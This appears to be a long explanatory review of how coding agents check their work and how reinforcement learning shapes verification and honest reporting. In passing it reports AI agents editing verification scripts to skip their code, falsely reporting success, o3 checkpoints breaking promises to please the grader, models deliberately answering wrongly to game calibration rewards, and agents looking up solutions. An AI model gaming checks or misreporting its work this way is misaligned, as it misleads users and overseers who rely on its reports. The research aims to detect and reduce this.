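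If the trial order succeeds, the chance of an error drops to about 2.3%, so a second check with the same cost and strength isn't worth running. Repeating the same order would help even less, because it would miss the same faults.

An agent rarely knows these numbers well, but rough estimates are often enough. In this example, the check would still be worth running even if the agent's estimate of the chance of an error were seven times too high.

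The trial order also raises false alarms, failing for 5% of working coupon fields. If each false alarm wastes 20 minutes, that adds about 0.8 minutes on average (0.82 × 0.05 × 20) and raises the threshold from 2.5% to about 3.7%. A check that rejects half of all correct work, as GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did in *SWEPatchTest*, would add about eight minutes.

The loss from a mistake is much larger if the next step is irreversible, such as deleting the shop's old discount records. If that mistake would waste 5,000 minutes, the same two-minute check is worth running even when the chance of an error is one in 2,000. An agent should also check its work before building on it, because in BOBA-Bench undetected faults made later requests fail more often.

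*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, makes this kind of decision well. In the simplest task, one of three boxes held a prize. The model could guess or look inside a box first, but each look multiplied the prize's value by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.8, a model that is 85% sure should guess, because guessing earns 85% of the prize's value on average and looking first earns at most 80%. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt stated the probability of the prize being in each box, and in 23% when it didn't.

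In a second task, the model had to write code to read a file in an unknown format. It always ran a test before its first attempt, even when the penalty for a failed attempt was small, and reinforcement learning didn't change this. Giving it estimates of the likely formats made its choices depend on the penalties, although after training its average score rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. Larger models may need less help, but developers can easily tell an agent its past success rate and how serious a mistake would be.

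### Using the product as a user would

The most direct check is to do what the user will do. The agent writes down the expected result, installs the product from a clean copy by following the project's instructions, and performs the task with realistic data. It does this in a browser for a website, or by writing a small separate program that imports the code for a library.

A clean install reveals whether the product depends on files or settings that exist only on the agent's machine. Using the product reveals buttons that do nothing and parts that nobody connected, but it misses paths the agent doesn't try and any differences between the test environment and the real one.

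The agent also has to recognise a fault when it sees one. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web applications, using patterns from thousands of real bug fixes. They gave each agent a running application and a limit of 300 actions, but no description of what the application should do. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, found 69 of the faults (72.6%). It had reached the relevant part of the screen for 21 of the 26 faults it missed.

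One agent in a simpler setup entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and wrote that it "works normally". Another saw a dialog stay open after creating an item and assumed it was meant to, so that users could create several. Faults that appear on a later screen were the hardest to find. In a copy of a cloud service's website, a new storage folder had the right name in the list, but the activity log on the home page showed a different name. Opus 5.5 found only four of the eight faults of this kind.

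Only 31% of Opus 5.5's reports matched a planted fault, but Wang and colleagues examined 20 of the others and found that 11 described real faults already in the applications. If that small sample is typical, about two-thirds of all its reports were right. When it found a planted fault, it repaired it 67 of 69 times.

A coding agent that checks its own feature can search for faults more easily because it knows what it changed. But it may still have the misunderstanding that caused the fault, whereas the agents in this benchmark did not.

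Agents find many more faults when they are given explicit expectations to test against. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had ten older models test 100 AI-built web applications. GPT-5.1 did best overall, but it found only 33% of the faults, and about three quarters of its reports on the checklist items were false alarms. Agents mistook slow pages for broken ones and tended to pass a feature when they saw no clear evidence against it. With a checklist written by people, GPT-5.1 found 63% of the faults.

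*WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns each written requirement into exact comparisons. After a tester adds a camera to a shopping cart, for example, the program checks that the subtotal rose by the camera's price and that the earlier items are still there. It found 96% of the planted bugs in four web applications, and 96% of its reports were right. These results depend on having written requirements for each test, so they aren't comparable with *GUITAR-Bench*.

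A general question about a screenshot is much less reliable. Teoh and colleagues asked five models, ten times each, whether a cart in a picture contained only one item, and got seven different answers. The coupon agent should therefore check whether the total is exactly $45, not whether the checkout page looks right.

### Reading back what the product saved

After any action that should save something, the agent should read the stored data. It can leave the page and come back, reload it, restart the program, and look directly in the database, since each step can reveal a different fault. Leaving and returning shows whether the application kept the change, while reloading shows whether the change existed only in the browser's memory. Reading the stored data would have revealed the missing database column that the 1,297 passing tests did not detect.

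Reading data back through the same code that wrote it can hide a fault. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an operating system that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote from scratch, together with the compiler that builds it. A faulty multiplication made compiled programs miscalculate positions in arrays (lists of values in memory). Tests that wrote an array and then read it still passed, because both steps used the same wrong positions. The fault appeared only when a program read an array that Linux had written.

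When it can, an agent should read saved data with a separate tool, such as a database query typed by hand. Even then, the check shows only that the product saved the value, which may still be wrong.

### Comparing with a reference implementation

If a trusted version of the software exists, the agent can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This suits rewrites, translations and speed improvements. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) recommends starting both versions from identical copies of the data and comparing everything that matters to the user, including returned values, files, network requests and errors.

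The comparison catches differences nobody thought to write a test for, and the agent doesn't have to work out the expected results. It misses faults that both versions share and inputs that the agent doesn't try. It can also flag differences that don't matter, such as the time printed in a log. For a new feature like the coupon field, there may be no reference to compare against.

### Property-based and randomised tests

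A *property-based test* checks a general rule on many generated inputs. For the coupon field, the rule could be that SAVE10 reduces any total by 10%, rounded to the cent. A testing tool would generate hundreds of carts, and code that always took off $5 would fail on almost all of them. When a test fails, the tool usually searches for a smaller input that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

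The rule that a test checks may be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses half of the numbers and sorts the rest would pass. The test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

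False alarms arise when the generator produces inputs that the program isn't guaranteed to accept, or when the agent tests for behaviour that nobody guaranteed. Some behaviour is also hard to observe from outside. For example, a test could only reveal how the scheduling program cronie reads a line of its settings by exceeding one of the program's limits.

These tests can find faults that years of ordinary testing missed. Naziri and colleagues had agents write them for ten widely used programs, including PostgreSQL and GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three, and not yet responded to the rest.

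In an older study, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent examined 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid, which comes to about $10 per valid report. They considered only 32% both valid and worth reporting, which raises the cost to about $17. The true costs were probably higher, because the researchers drew their sample from the reports a language model had ranked highest.

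### Disabling the new code

The agent can also replace the new code with code that does nothing and run the tests again, as Ma and colleagues did in their audit of the table library. If every test still passes, either the tests don't cover the feature or the product doesn't use the new code. The agent then has to restore the code and rerun the tests, so that its last result applies to the version it delivers.

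Removing code to see whether a test fails takes little time and needs no new tests, but a failure only shows that some test depends on the code. If the coupon agent removed the request to the payment service, its tests would fail as they should, because they expect a total of $45. That failure would not reveal that the request has the wrong field name.

### Asking a reviewer to find faults

A separate reviewer can notice things the tests didn't cover. The reviewer should be asked to find faults rather than to approve the work, although this can also make it more doubtful of everything. In BOBA-Bench, a second agent's verdict was barely better than chance.

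Reviewers also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts their mistaken objections into types. Reviewers invented requirements, worried about extreme cases that the request didn't cover, or treated code as wrong because it could be faster. An agent that accepted such an objection would change working code for no good reason.

The agent should ask the reviewer for an example that fails and then run it, which helps to expose false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix led them to flag correct programs more often. But when they rightly rejected a program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted fault, according to another model's assessment. Such explanations make real faults easier to repair.

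### Combining checks in an operating system

TinyMonOS shows how several checks can each catch faults that the others miss. Monperrus set the goals and wrote none of the code. The agent ran its main test scripts 125 times, and 23 runs failed. The transcript contains 113 faults, of which 45 produced no error message. In one of them, every "b" that a user typed acted as a backspace. The agent's test caught this because it compared the machine's output with the expected text. A test that only waited for a crash would have missed it.

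The agent used three kinds of oracle. Some tests compared the output with an expected result. Others compared the agent's tools with established ones, for example by checking that its linker, which joins pieces of compiled code, produced exactly the same file. In the third kind, the new compiler and its companion tools compiled their own source code twice in succession, and the two results had to match exactly.

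The third oracle needs neither an expected result nor a reference, but tools that reproduce themselves perfectly can still translate other programs wrongly. Starting the whole operating system caught errors that this check missed. In one case, the assembler, which produces machine code, mishandled an instruction that none of its own tests used. The system's startup code used that instruction, so the machine failed to start.

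The agent made most of its corrections using 16 small test programs that ran in seconds, then confirmed them with a slower test, starting the machine. When the slow test revealed a fault, the agent added a fast test for that kind of fault. This pattern is sensible for most projects because the agent can run the fast tests after every edit and save the slow one for versions that might be finished.

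Another 12 faults were in the checks themselves. Some commands printed "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had failed. One script waited for a startup message that the machine had already printed. The emulator (the program that simulated the machine) discarded anything printed before the script connected, so a working system appeared broken.

Monperrus recommends running each new check on a system that is known to work, and treating a missing verdict as a failure. Running the check on a version with a deliberate fault also helps, since a check that always reports success would pass the first trial. For the coupon field, the agent could place one order with a valid code and another with a code that doesn't exist.

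This was one session with one model, and other agents compiled the list of faults from the transcript. The session shows that the approach can work on a difficult project, but not how much each check contributed.

### Who should do the checking

The agent that wrote the code can usually check it with the least effort, because it knows what it changed and already has the project open. It should run the product and read back the data itself. But any misunderstanding that shaped the code may also affect how the agent judges the result.

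The software around an agent can ensure that a check takes place. *Verify*, a short guide to working with coding agents, describes a *stop hook*, a script that runs the tests and prevents the agent from finishing until they pass. Instructions can also reserve resources for a final check. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) limited how many times agents could start a 3D graphics program, and Codex's prompt included an instruction to save the last start for validating the finished version.

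A stop hook can't check whether the tests are the right ones, and an agent under pressure to pass may try to change them. CodeReport Global describes a project in which agents reconstructed a game's source code, and some edited the verification script to skip their functions. The team moved the checks to CI and made sure CI would detect changes to the script.

A second agent can test a product it didn't write, but this costs more. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which one agent planned an application, another built it and a third tested it in a browser. The builder and the tester first agreed on criteria for "done", including 27 for one part of a program for making video games. When an agent built that program alone, the game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents' version was playable but cost over 20 times as much.

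The planner had also written a much more detailed specification, so the tester was not the only difference. Anthropic says Claude is "a poor QA agent", or tester, without special instructions. It would find a real problem, conclude that it didn't matter, and approve the work. An engineer had to compare its judgements with his own and revise its instructions several times. With a newer model, the tester was worth its cost only on work that the builder couldn't do reliably alone.

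Adding more agents won't necessarily catch the faults that one agent misses. In *GUITAR-Bench*, six models in the simpler setup together found 53 different faults, fewer than Claude Code found by itself, and 18 of the 95 faults were not found by any agent.

A person is the best judge of what the user wants, and may be the only one who can use certain accounts or devices. But people's time is limited, so the agent should ask them to run a short, specific check, such as the $50 test order.

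### When to ask the user

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how engineers at Salesforce decided which questions should reach a person. Their first system asked about almost everything, including which command ran the tests. They then separated *lookup* questions, whose answers exist somewhere in the project, from *judgment* questions, which require someone to make a choice. Agents now have to answer lookup questions themselves and cite their evidence.

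For one feature of a tool that designs mobile apps, the only question left was whether the program should clear a field's whole value or keep its fixed text when a user disconnected the field from its data source. No file contained the answer, so the agents asked the team, whose choice contradicted an assumption in the draft specification. Because they asked before writing the code, the agents could correct the specification and the tests first. This is a company's account of its own system, based on two pieces of work, but the distinction between questions that files can answer and questions that people must answer is useful elsewhere.

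The payment service probably documents the name of the coupon field, so the agent should check that documentation before it asks the owner anything. The owner should decide whether a customer may use SAVE10 twice, because that is a matter of judgment.

Missing access is another good reason to ask. If the payment service rejects the agent's request because the shop has no test key, more attempts won't help. The agent shouldn't invent a key, search for someone else's or switch to the live service without permission. It can finish the parts that don't need access and then write:

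> The payment service rejected my test request because no test key is set. Could you add one, or place a $50 order with SAVE10 yourself? The total should be $45.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar standard to grade agents. A well-grounded report names the condition that blocked the work and cites evidence the agent observed. Handing a problem to the user counts as a failure if the agent could have recovered from it. An agent should therefore retry after a brief network error, but not keep retrying when it lacks permission.

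### When more checking does harm

Extra checks can take a lot of work and find little. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Claude Code found 69 faults with its first 300 actions and only about three more with another 200. With a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash, a second run of the whole test raised the average share of faults found from 25% to 35%, but the fourth run added less than five percentage points.

The timing of a check can matter more than the number of checks. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model assessed a coding agent's proposed actions before the agent took them. When the model assessed every step, the agent solved 76.0% of the tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost. When it assessed only the final steps, about 4% of the total, the agent solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the usual cost. The success rates are practically the same, so most of the extra assessments added nothing.

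*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) defines redundant verification as re-establishing a settled fact without new evidence, and gives an example from a run whose prompt called for maximum certainty. Before running another check, an agent can ask what fault it might reveal that earlier checks would have missed. If the agent can't name one, it should stop. Rerunning the same 48 tests on unchanged code rarely meets this standard.

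Some checks have side effects. A test order in a live shop may charge a card, reduce the stock and ship a parcel that no one ordered. The agent should use a test account where one exists, label its test data and remove it afterwards. If it can't undo the effects, it should ask the user first, even when the check would be worth running, because the user may know of consequences that the agent doesn't.

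Checking can also lead an agent to make changes nobody asked for. In Anthropic's experiments with website design, the builder's work tended to become more complicated with each round of criticism, and the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Repairs can break working code, as they did in BOBA-Bench. An agent should save each version that passes its checks so that it can go back to that version later. If the trial order reveals an old mistake in the shop's shipping charges, the agent should tell the owner and leave the shipping code alone unless the coupon field depends on it.

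## Training agents to verify beyond the tests they are given

Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to verify their work changed little, and a stop hook enforces only the checks that somebody chose in advance. An agent has to learn in training to look for other faults on its own. Coding models learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task, usually by running a test suite, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

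### How a test suite becomes a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team prepares such tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models. A program takes a change developers made on GitHub to resolve a reported issue. It separates their fix from their tests, restores the project to its earlier state and builds a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The agent then receives the issue and the old code, and earns the reward if its final version passes the tests.

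In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a model makes six attempts at the coupon field and three pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.5. In the method's simplest form, each passing attempt counts as +0.5 and each failing one as −0.5. Training makes everything the model did in the passing attempts more likely, including when it stopped and what it wrote in its final report.

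Suppose one of the passing attempts used the wrong field name, which the mock accepted. It gets the same +0.5 as the attempts that work. Suppose also that one failing attempt ends with "coupon codes now work" and another with a warning that nobody has tried the real payment service. Both get −0.5, because the reward depends only on the final code. Over many tasks, a model could learn that the goal is to pass and that accurately reporting doubt does not increase the reward.

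This incentive is weaker if the tests are hidden and check more than the agent can see. A model that tries the coupon button and corrects the field name will then pass more often than one that doesn't. The reward encourages the model to verify its work, but only where the hidden tests check it.

### Business software that accepts bad decisions

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested what happens when software reports coding errors but not bad decisions. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 had to complete 20 tasks by writing and running code. A separate program then compared the company's database with the correct result.

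In one task, the agent was supposed to order only from American suppliers. The database recorded each supplier's country, but the agent chose suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names. In another, it split an employee's holiday although the rules required consecutive days. Odoo returned errors for wrong field names and malformed requests, but it accepted decisions that broke the company's rules. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded.

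Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code, where error messages and passing tests give clear feedback, teaches models to treat code that runs as a completed task. They didn't test this explanation by comparing models with different training. A simpler explanation is that Odoo gave the agents no sign of a mistake, so even an agent without such training might have believed it had succeeded. Both models are also well behind today's best.

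### What a reward for correct answers teaches about doubt

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter open model to repair code and to write a test for each repair. When they rewarded only correct repairs, the share of issues the model solved on its first attempt rose from 35.2% to 39.6%. But it hardly improved at judging whether a repair was correct. Of the repairs that its own tests accepted, the share that were correct rose from 26.8% to 28.5%.

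However, the same training, which rewarded correct code, made the model slightly better at testing. On a fixed set of repairs, its tests rejected 78% of the wrong ones, up from 73%, and accepted 74% of the correct ones, up from 72%.

Results on stated confidence support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then answered 63% correctly. Its calibration error was 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, the same as if it had claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Before training, its calibration error was 0.53, because it gave more wrong answers. So the reward didn't create the overconfidence or remove it. On six other sets of questions, where training didn't make the model more accurate, its average calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

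Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning on a model's confidence depends on the tools the model uses. They measured a small model's average confidence on questions it got wrong. Reinforcement learning with web search raised this from 88% without tools to 95% on one set of questions. Reinforcement learning with a tool for running code lowered it from 97% to 89% on a set of maths problems. Feedback from running code can therefore reduce overconfidence, although 89% is still far too high for wrong answers.

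### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

If models learn to pursue the reward itself, their behaviour should change when their beliefs about the reward change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

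The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and also had to complete a coding task that required the tool.

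| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports and in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly chose the style they believed the grader preferred over the one they believed users or OpenAI's leadership preferred. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

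The experiment covers one training run and mostly short tasks, and on some sets of tasks the increase was small or uncertain. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model try to satisfy its grader, but it doesn't show that models mistake a pass for a working product. The coupon agent believes that the button works, whereas the late version often acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was breaking its promise.

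### Better tests and records of how the agent passed

The most obvious remedy is to base the model's reward on better tests. The Qwen Team uses an agent to judge whether each training task is clear and whether its tests match the request. Some tasks referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests expected the original developer's typos. When the team removed tasks with such problems, training produced better results on two benchmarks and about the same on a third.

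The team also monitors how agents pass. In its training data, one Qwen model passed 60% of the time overall but 72% of the time when it had looked up the solution, so a reward based only on the tests would encourage looking up solutions. In another 30% of attempts, the model fitted its code too closely to the visible tests. Only 52% of these attempts passed, so the hidden tests already discouraged this.

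With both the task filter and the monitoring in place, the share of benchmark tasks that the model solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is strong evidence that developers can discourage known ways of cheating. These measures don't help with the coupon field if the hidden tests also use a mock that accepts any name, because an agent can then pass without cheating even if the button does nothing.

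*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) replaces the tests with formal proof, so the reward doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. For the coupon field, the specification would still have to describe the payment service correctly.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct and include the accuracy of that estimate in the reward. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error that the Brier score uses:

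reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the model earns most on average by stating *q* = *p*. Its average reward is then

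*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>.

For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it says 70%, but only 0.40 if it says 100%. A rule that gives the highest average reward for stating the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*<sup>2</sup> on average, so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

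Compared with a reward for correct answers alone, this reward lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the questions used for training, while accuracy stayed almost the same (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On maths problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On the six other sets of questions, it was 0.21, less than half the error with the ordinary reward but still large. Prompting the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

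Giving calibration too much weight in the reward can encourage wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes "confidence reward hacking", in which a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence is accurate. Suppose the squared error in the model's confidence counts twice as much as correctness. A model that has a probability *p* of being right, and honestly states that as its confidence, then earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 50%. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards sometimes did this.

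Even with Damani and colleagues' weights, a correct answer earns no more than a wrong one when both are given with 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues call this a "safe failure" loophole. Their alternative reward still depends on confidence, but it is at least 1 for every correct answer and at most 0 for every wrong one. In agents that search for information, it reduced calibration error by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

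An agent's confidence also matters while it is still working. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a method that scores the confidence an agent states at every step against the outcome of the attempt. In a text game, this cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In the coupon field example, such an agent might know that payment features often go wrong without knowing that this particular button doesn't work.

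These experiments on confidence did not train agents to change existing software projects. Training a coding agent this way would also require a reliable check of whether its finished work is correct. If that check were a set of tests with a permissive mock, the agent would learn to predict whether the tests pass, and those predictions could be perfectly calibrated even if the button did nothing.

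### Training on tests that catch wrong work

Mohsin and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for writing tests that reject wrong repairs. For each issue, the model writes a repair and a test. A program alters the repair to introduce faults, for instance by changing a boundary or removing an effect. It also collects the model's other attempts at the same issue. The benchmark's own tests determine which of these repairs are wrong, and the model receives a higher reward when its test rejects more of the wrong ones.

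The model's reward drops by 0.5 if its test accepts a wrong repair the model wrote, and by 0.25 if the test rejects a correct one. The method also gives extra credit to individual comparisons in a test that catch faults, especially faults the other comparisons miss. A correct repair always receives more reward than a wrong one, so the model can't gain by writing bad code and a test that exposes it.

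The results below come from the same fixed collection of repairs. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a pass.

| Training | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 72.0% | 2.7 |
| Reward for correct repairs only | 78.0% | 74.0% | 3.4 |
| Reward for repairs and tests | 87.4% | 80.0% | 6.3 |

The new reward also raised the share of issues the model solved on its first attempt to 43.0%, compared with 39.6% when only correct repairs earned a reward. Before training, the model's typical test contained no comparisons, so it could fail only if the program crashed. After training, the typical test contained 11. These are the most encouraging self-verification results here because the model got better at both writing code and judging it.

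The improvement was smaller for unfamiliar mistakes. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of faults of the kinds used in training, but only 74% of wrong repairs that other models had produced naturally. The method also leaves out any faulty version that passes the benchmark's tests, so if those tests accept the wrong coupon field, the model never learns that the field is wrong.

Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of tests that separated correct patches from incorrect ones. This raised the share of tasks on which every verdict was correct from 1.29% to 3.88%. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a separate model to review coding agents' work. The reviewer receives a reward of +1 when it correctly predicts whether the work passes its tests and −1 otherwise, so it too can learn to miss what the tests miss.

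### Tasks in which passing checks hide a fault

Developers can train the agent on tasks where the visible checks pass even when the work is broken, and base the reward on a hidden check of the deliverable. The matched copies of the web shop would suit this if the grader placed an order using a realistic copy of the payment service.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and all of them pass the visible tests. If those tests determine the reward, every attempt earns the same and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Suppose instead that the hidden order determines the reward. In three attempts the model places a trial order, finds the fault and corrects it. In the other five it stops after the tests, but two of these succeed because they happen to have the right name. With five successes in eight attempts, the average reward is 0.625. The attempts with a trial order score 0.375 above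 that, and the others score 0.225 below it on average, so training makes trial orders more likely.

Ivanov and colleagues' business tasks already have this structure, since Odoo accepts bad decisions that a hidden comparison of the database detects. The Qwen Team does something similar for web pages, with a grading agent that opens the finished page in a browser and uses it. This makes it harder to get a reward for long but faulty code than it would be with a judge that only reads the source.

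The main risk is that the model learns to look for one kind of fault instead of learning to verify its work in general. If every training task hides a fault behind a mock, the model may learn to distrust mocks and still overlook a missing database column. As in an evaluation, the faults need to vary, and many tasks should contain none, so that the model also learns when to stop checking.

### Rewards for accurate reports

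Training can reward the model's report separately. Suppose a true claim of success earns 1 point, an expression of doubt earns 0, and a false claim loses a fixed number of points. After the shop's tests, the coupon agent is 82% confident that the coupon field works. As before, a trial order succeeds for 95% of working coupon fields and 10% of broken ones. For simplicity, the agent can't repair a fault it finds. The table shows the agent's average reward.

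| Penalty for a false claim | Claims success without checking | Expresses doubt without checking | Places a trial order and reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 99 | −17.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

With no penalty for wrongly claiming success, the agent does best by always claiming it, since a trial order could only lead it to withhold a claim that carried no risk. With a penalty of 3, placing the trial order is clearly the best choice. With a penalty of 99, the agent does best by always expressing doubt. Even after a successful trial order, the chance of a fault is about 2%, which is too high for such a large penalty, so the agent has no reason to place one.

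Tan and colleagues describe a general rule from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues. If the agent should claim success only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 99 to 99%. With a penalty of 3, an agent that is 70% confident would lose 0.2 points on average by claiming success, so it does better to report its doubt.

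Rewarding doubt can also teach the agent to hedge every time. If any warning earned 0.95 points, the agent would average 0.95 by always warning the user but only about 0.92 by placing the trial order, even with a penalty of 3. If an accurate report of failure earned as much as a working feature, the agent could earn the same reward by doing no work and truthfully saying so. Working software therefore has to earn more than an accurate report that the software is broken.

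Some parts of a report are easy to grade. For example, a program can check the claim "all 48 tests pass on the final version" against the record of the agent's commands. But a person or another model has to judge whether a warning is specific and useful, and Advani found that model judges tend to accept the claims in a confident closing message.

Højmark and colleagues' results give indirect support for rewarding accurate reports. The late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But the same experiment suggests that this honesty might disappear if the model believed the reward had changed.

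### Training on principles and reasons

Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour may produce habits that depend less on the particular reward. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test, but not its results on separate audits.

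A similar approach for coding could explain to the agent why a shop owner needs to know that nobody has tried the coupon button, instead of only rewarding the agent for giving the right warning. The same explanation applies to a missing database column or an unused library. However, these experiments were about misbehaviour, not finding faults in software. An agent that wants to report accurately must still be able to notice what its tests left out, so training on reasons would probably have to be combined with practice at finding faults.

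### Every rewarded check becomes a target

Each of these remedies corrects an old check with a new one, and the model can learn to satisfy the new check too. Suppose developers reward the coupon agent for passing a hidden test that applies SAVE10 to a $50 order. The agent could pass by handling only that coupon. If they vary the coupon codes and amounts, it could copy the current list of coupon codes into the shop's software, which would work until the owner withdrew one. If they add a judge to read the source code, it could learn to write reassuring comments.

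The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, so developers must keep improving the checks too. It looks for checks that are easy to run at scale, reflect what the user wants and resist manipulation, but finds that the usual ones lack at least one of these qualities. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to manipulate, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges cover more but are easier to fool. Human experts are good at judging what the user wants and are hard to fool, but they can't review millions of attempts.

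Formal verification has the same limitation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs a verifier would accept. Its average reward was 0.752 on training tasks but 0.539 on separate tasks. The paper warns that a rising reward can reflect both real success and attempts to change the problem the verifier checks.

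Better checks are still useful despite the regress. Some shortcuts take more work than the task itself, and a model is unlikely to fake a discount under hundreds of conditions if calling the payment service is easier. The Qwen Team's monitoring shows that a new check can remove most known shortcuts while the model's legitimate results improve.

Developers can watch for the problem by keeping some checks out of training. In Mohsin and colleagues' study, the drop from 91% on familiar faults to 74% on natural ones showed how much of the skill was specific to the training faults. A held-out check stops being informative if developers repeatedly adjust the training to improve its result. It can also miss a model that behaves well whenever it believes it is being graded, which is why Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead of relying on its scores.

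Users' reactions can also serve as a reward, since users know what they wanted. The Qwen Team used them in training and gained 13.3 percentage points on one of its private benchmarks. But a shop owner who reads "coupon codes now work" may thank the agent before trying one, so training on immediate reactions can reward a confident false report. Waiting until the first customers have tried their coupons would delay the reward, but would be unlikely to reward a coupon button that does nothing.
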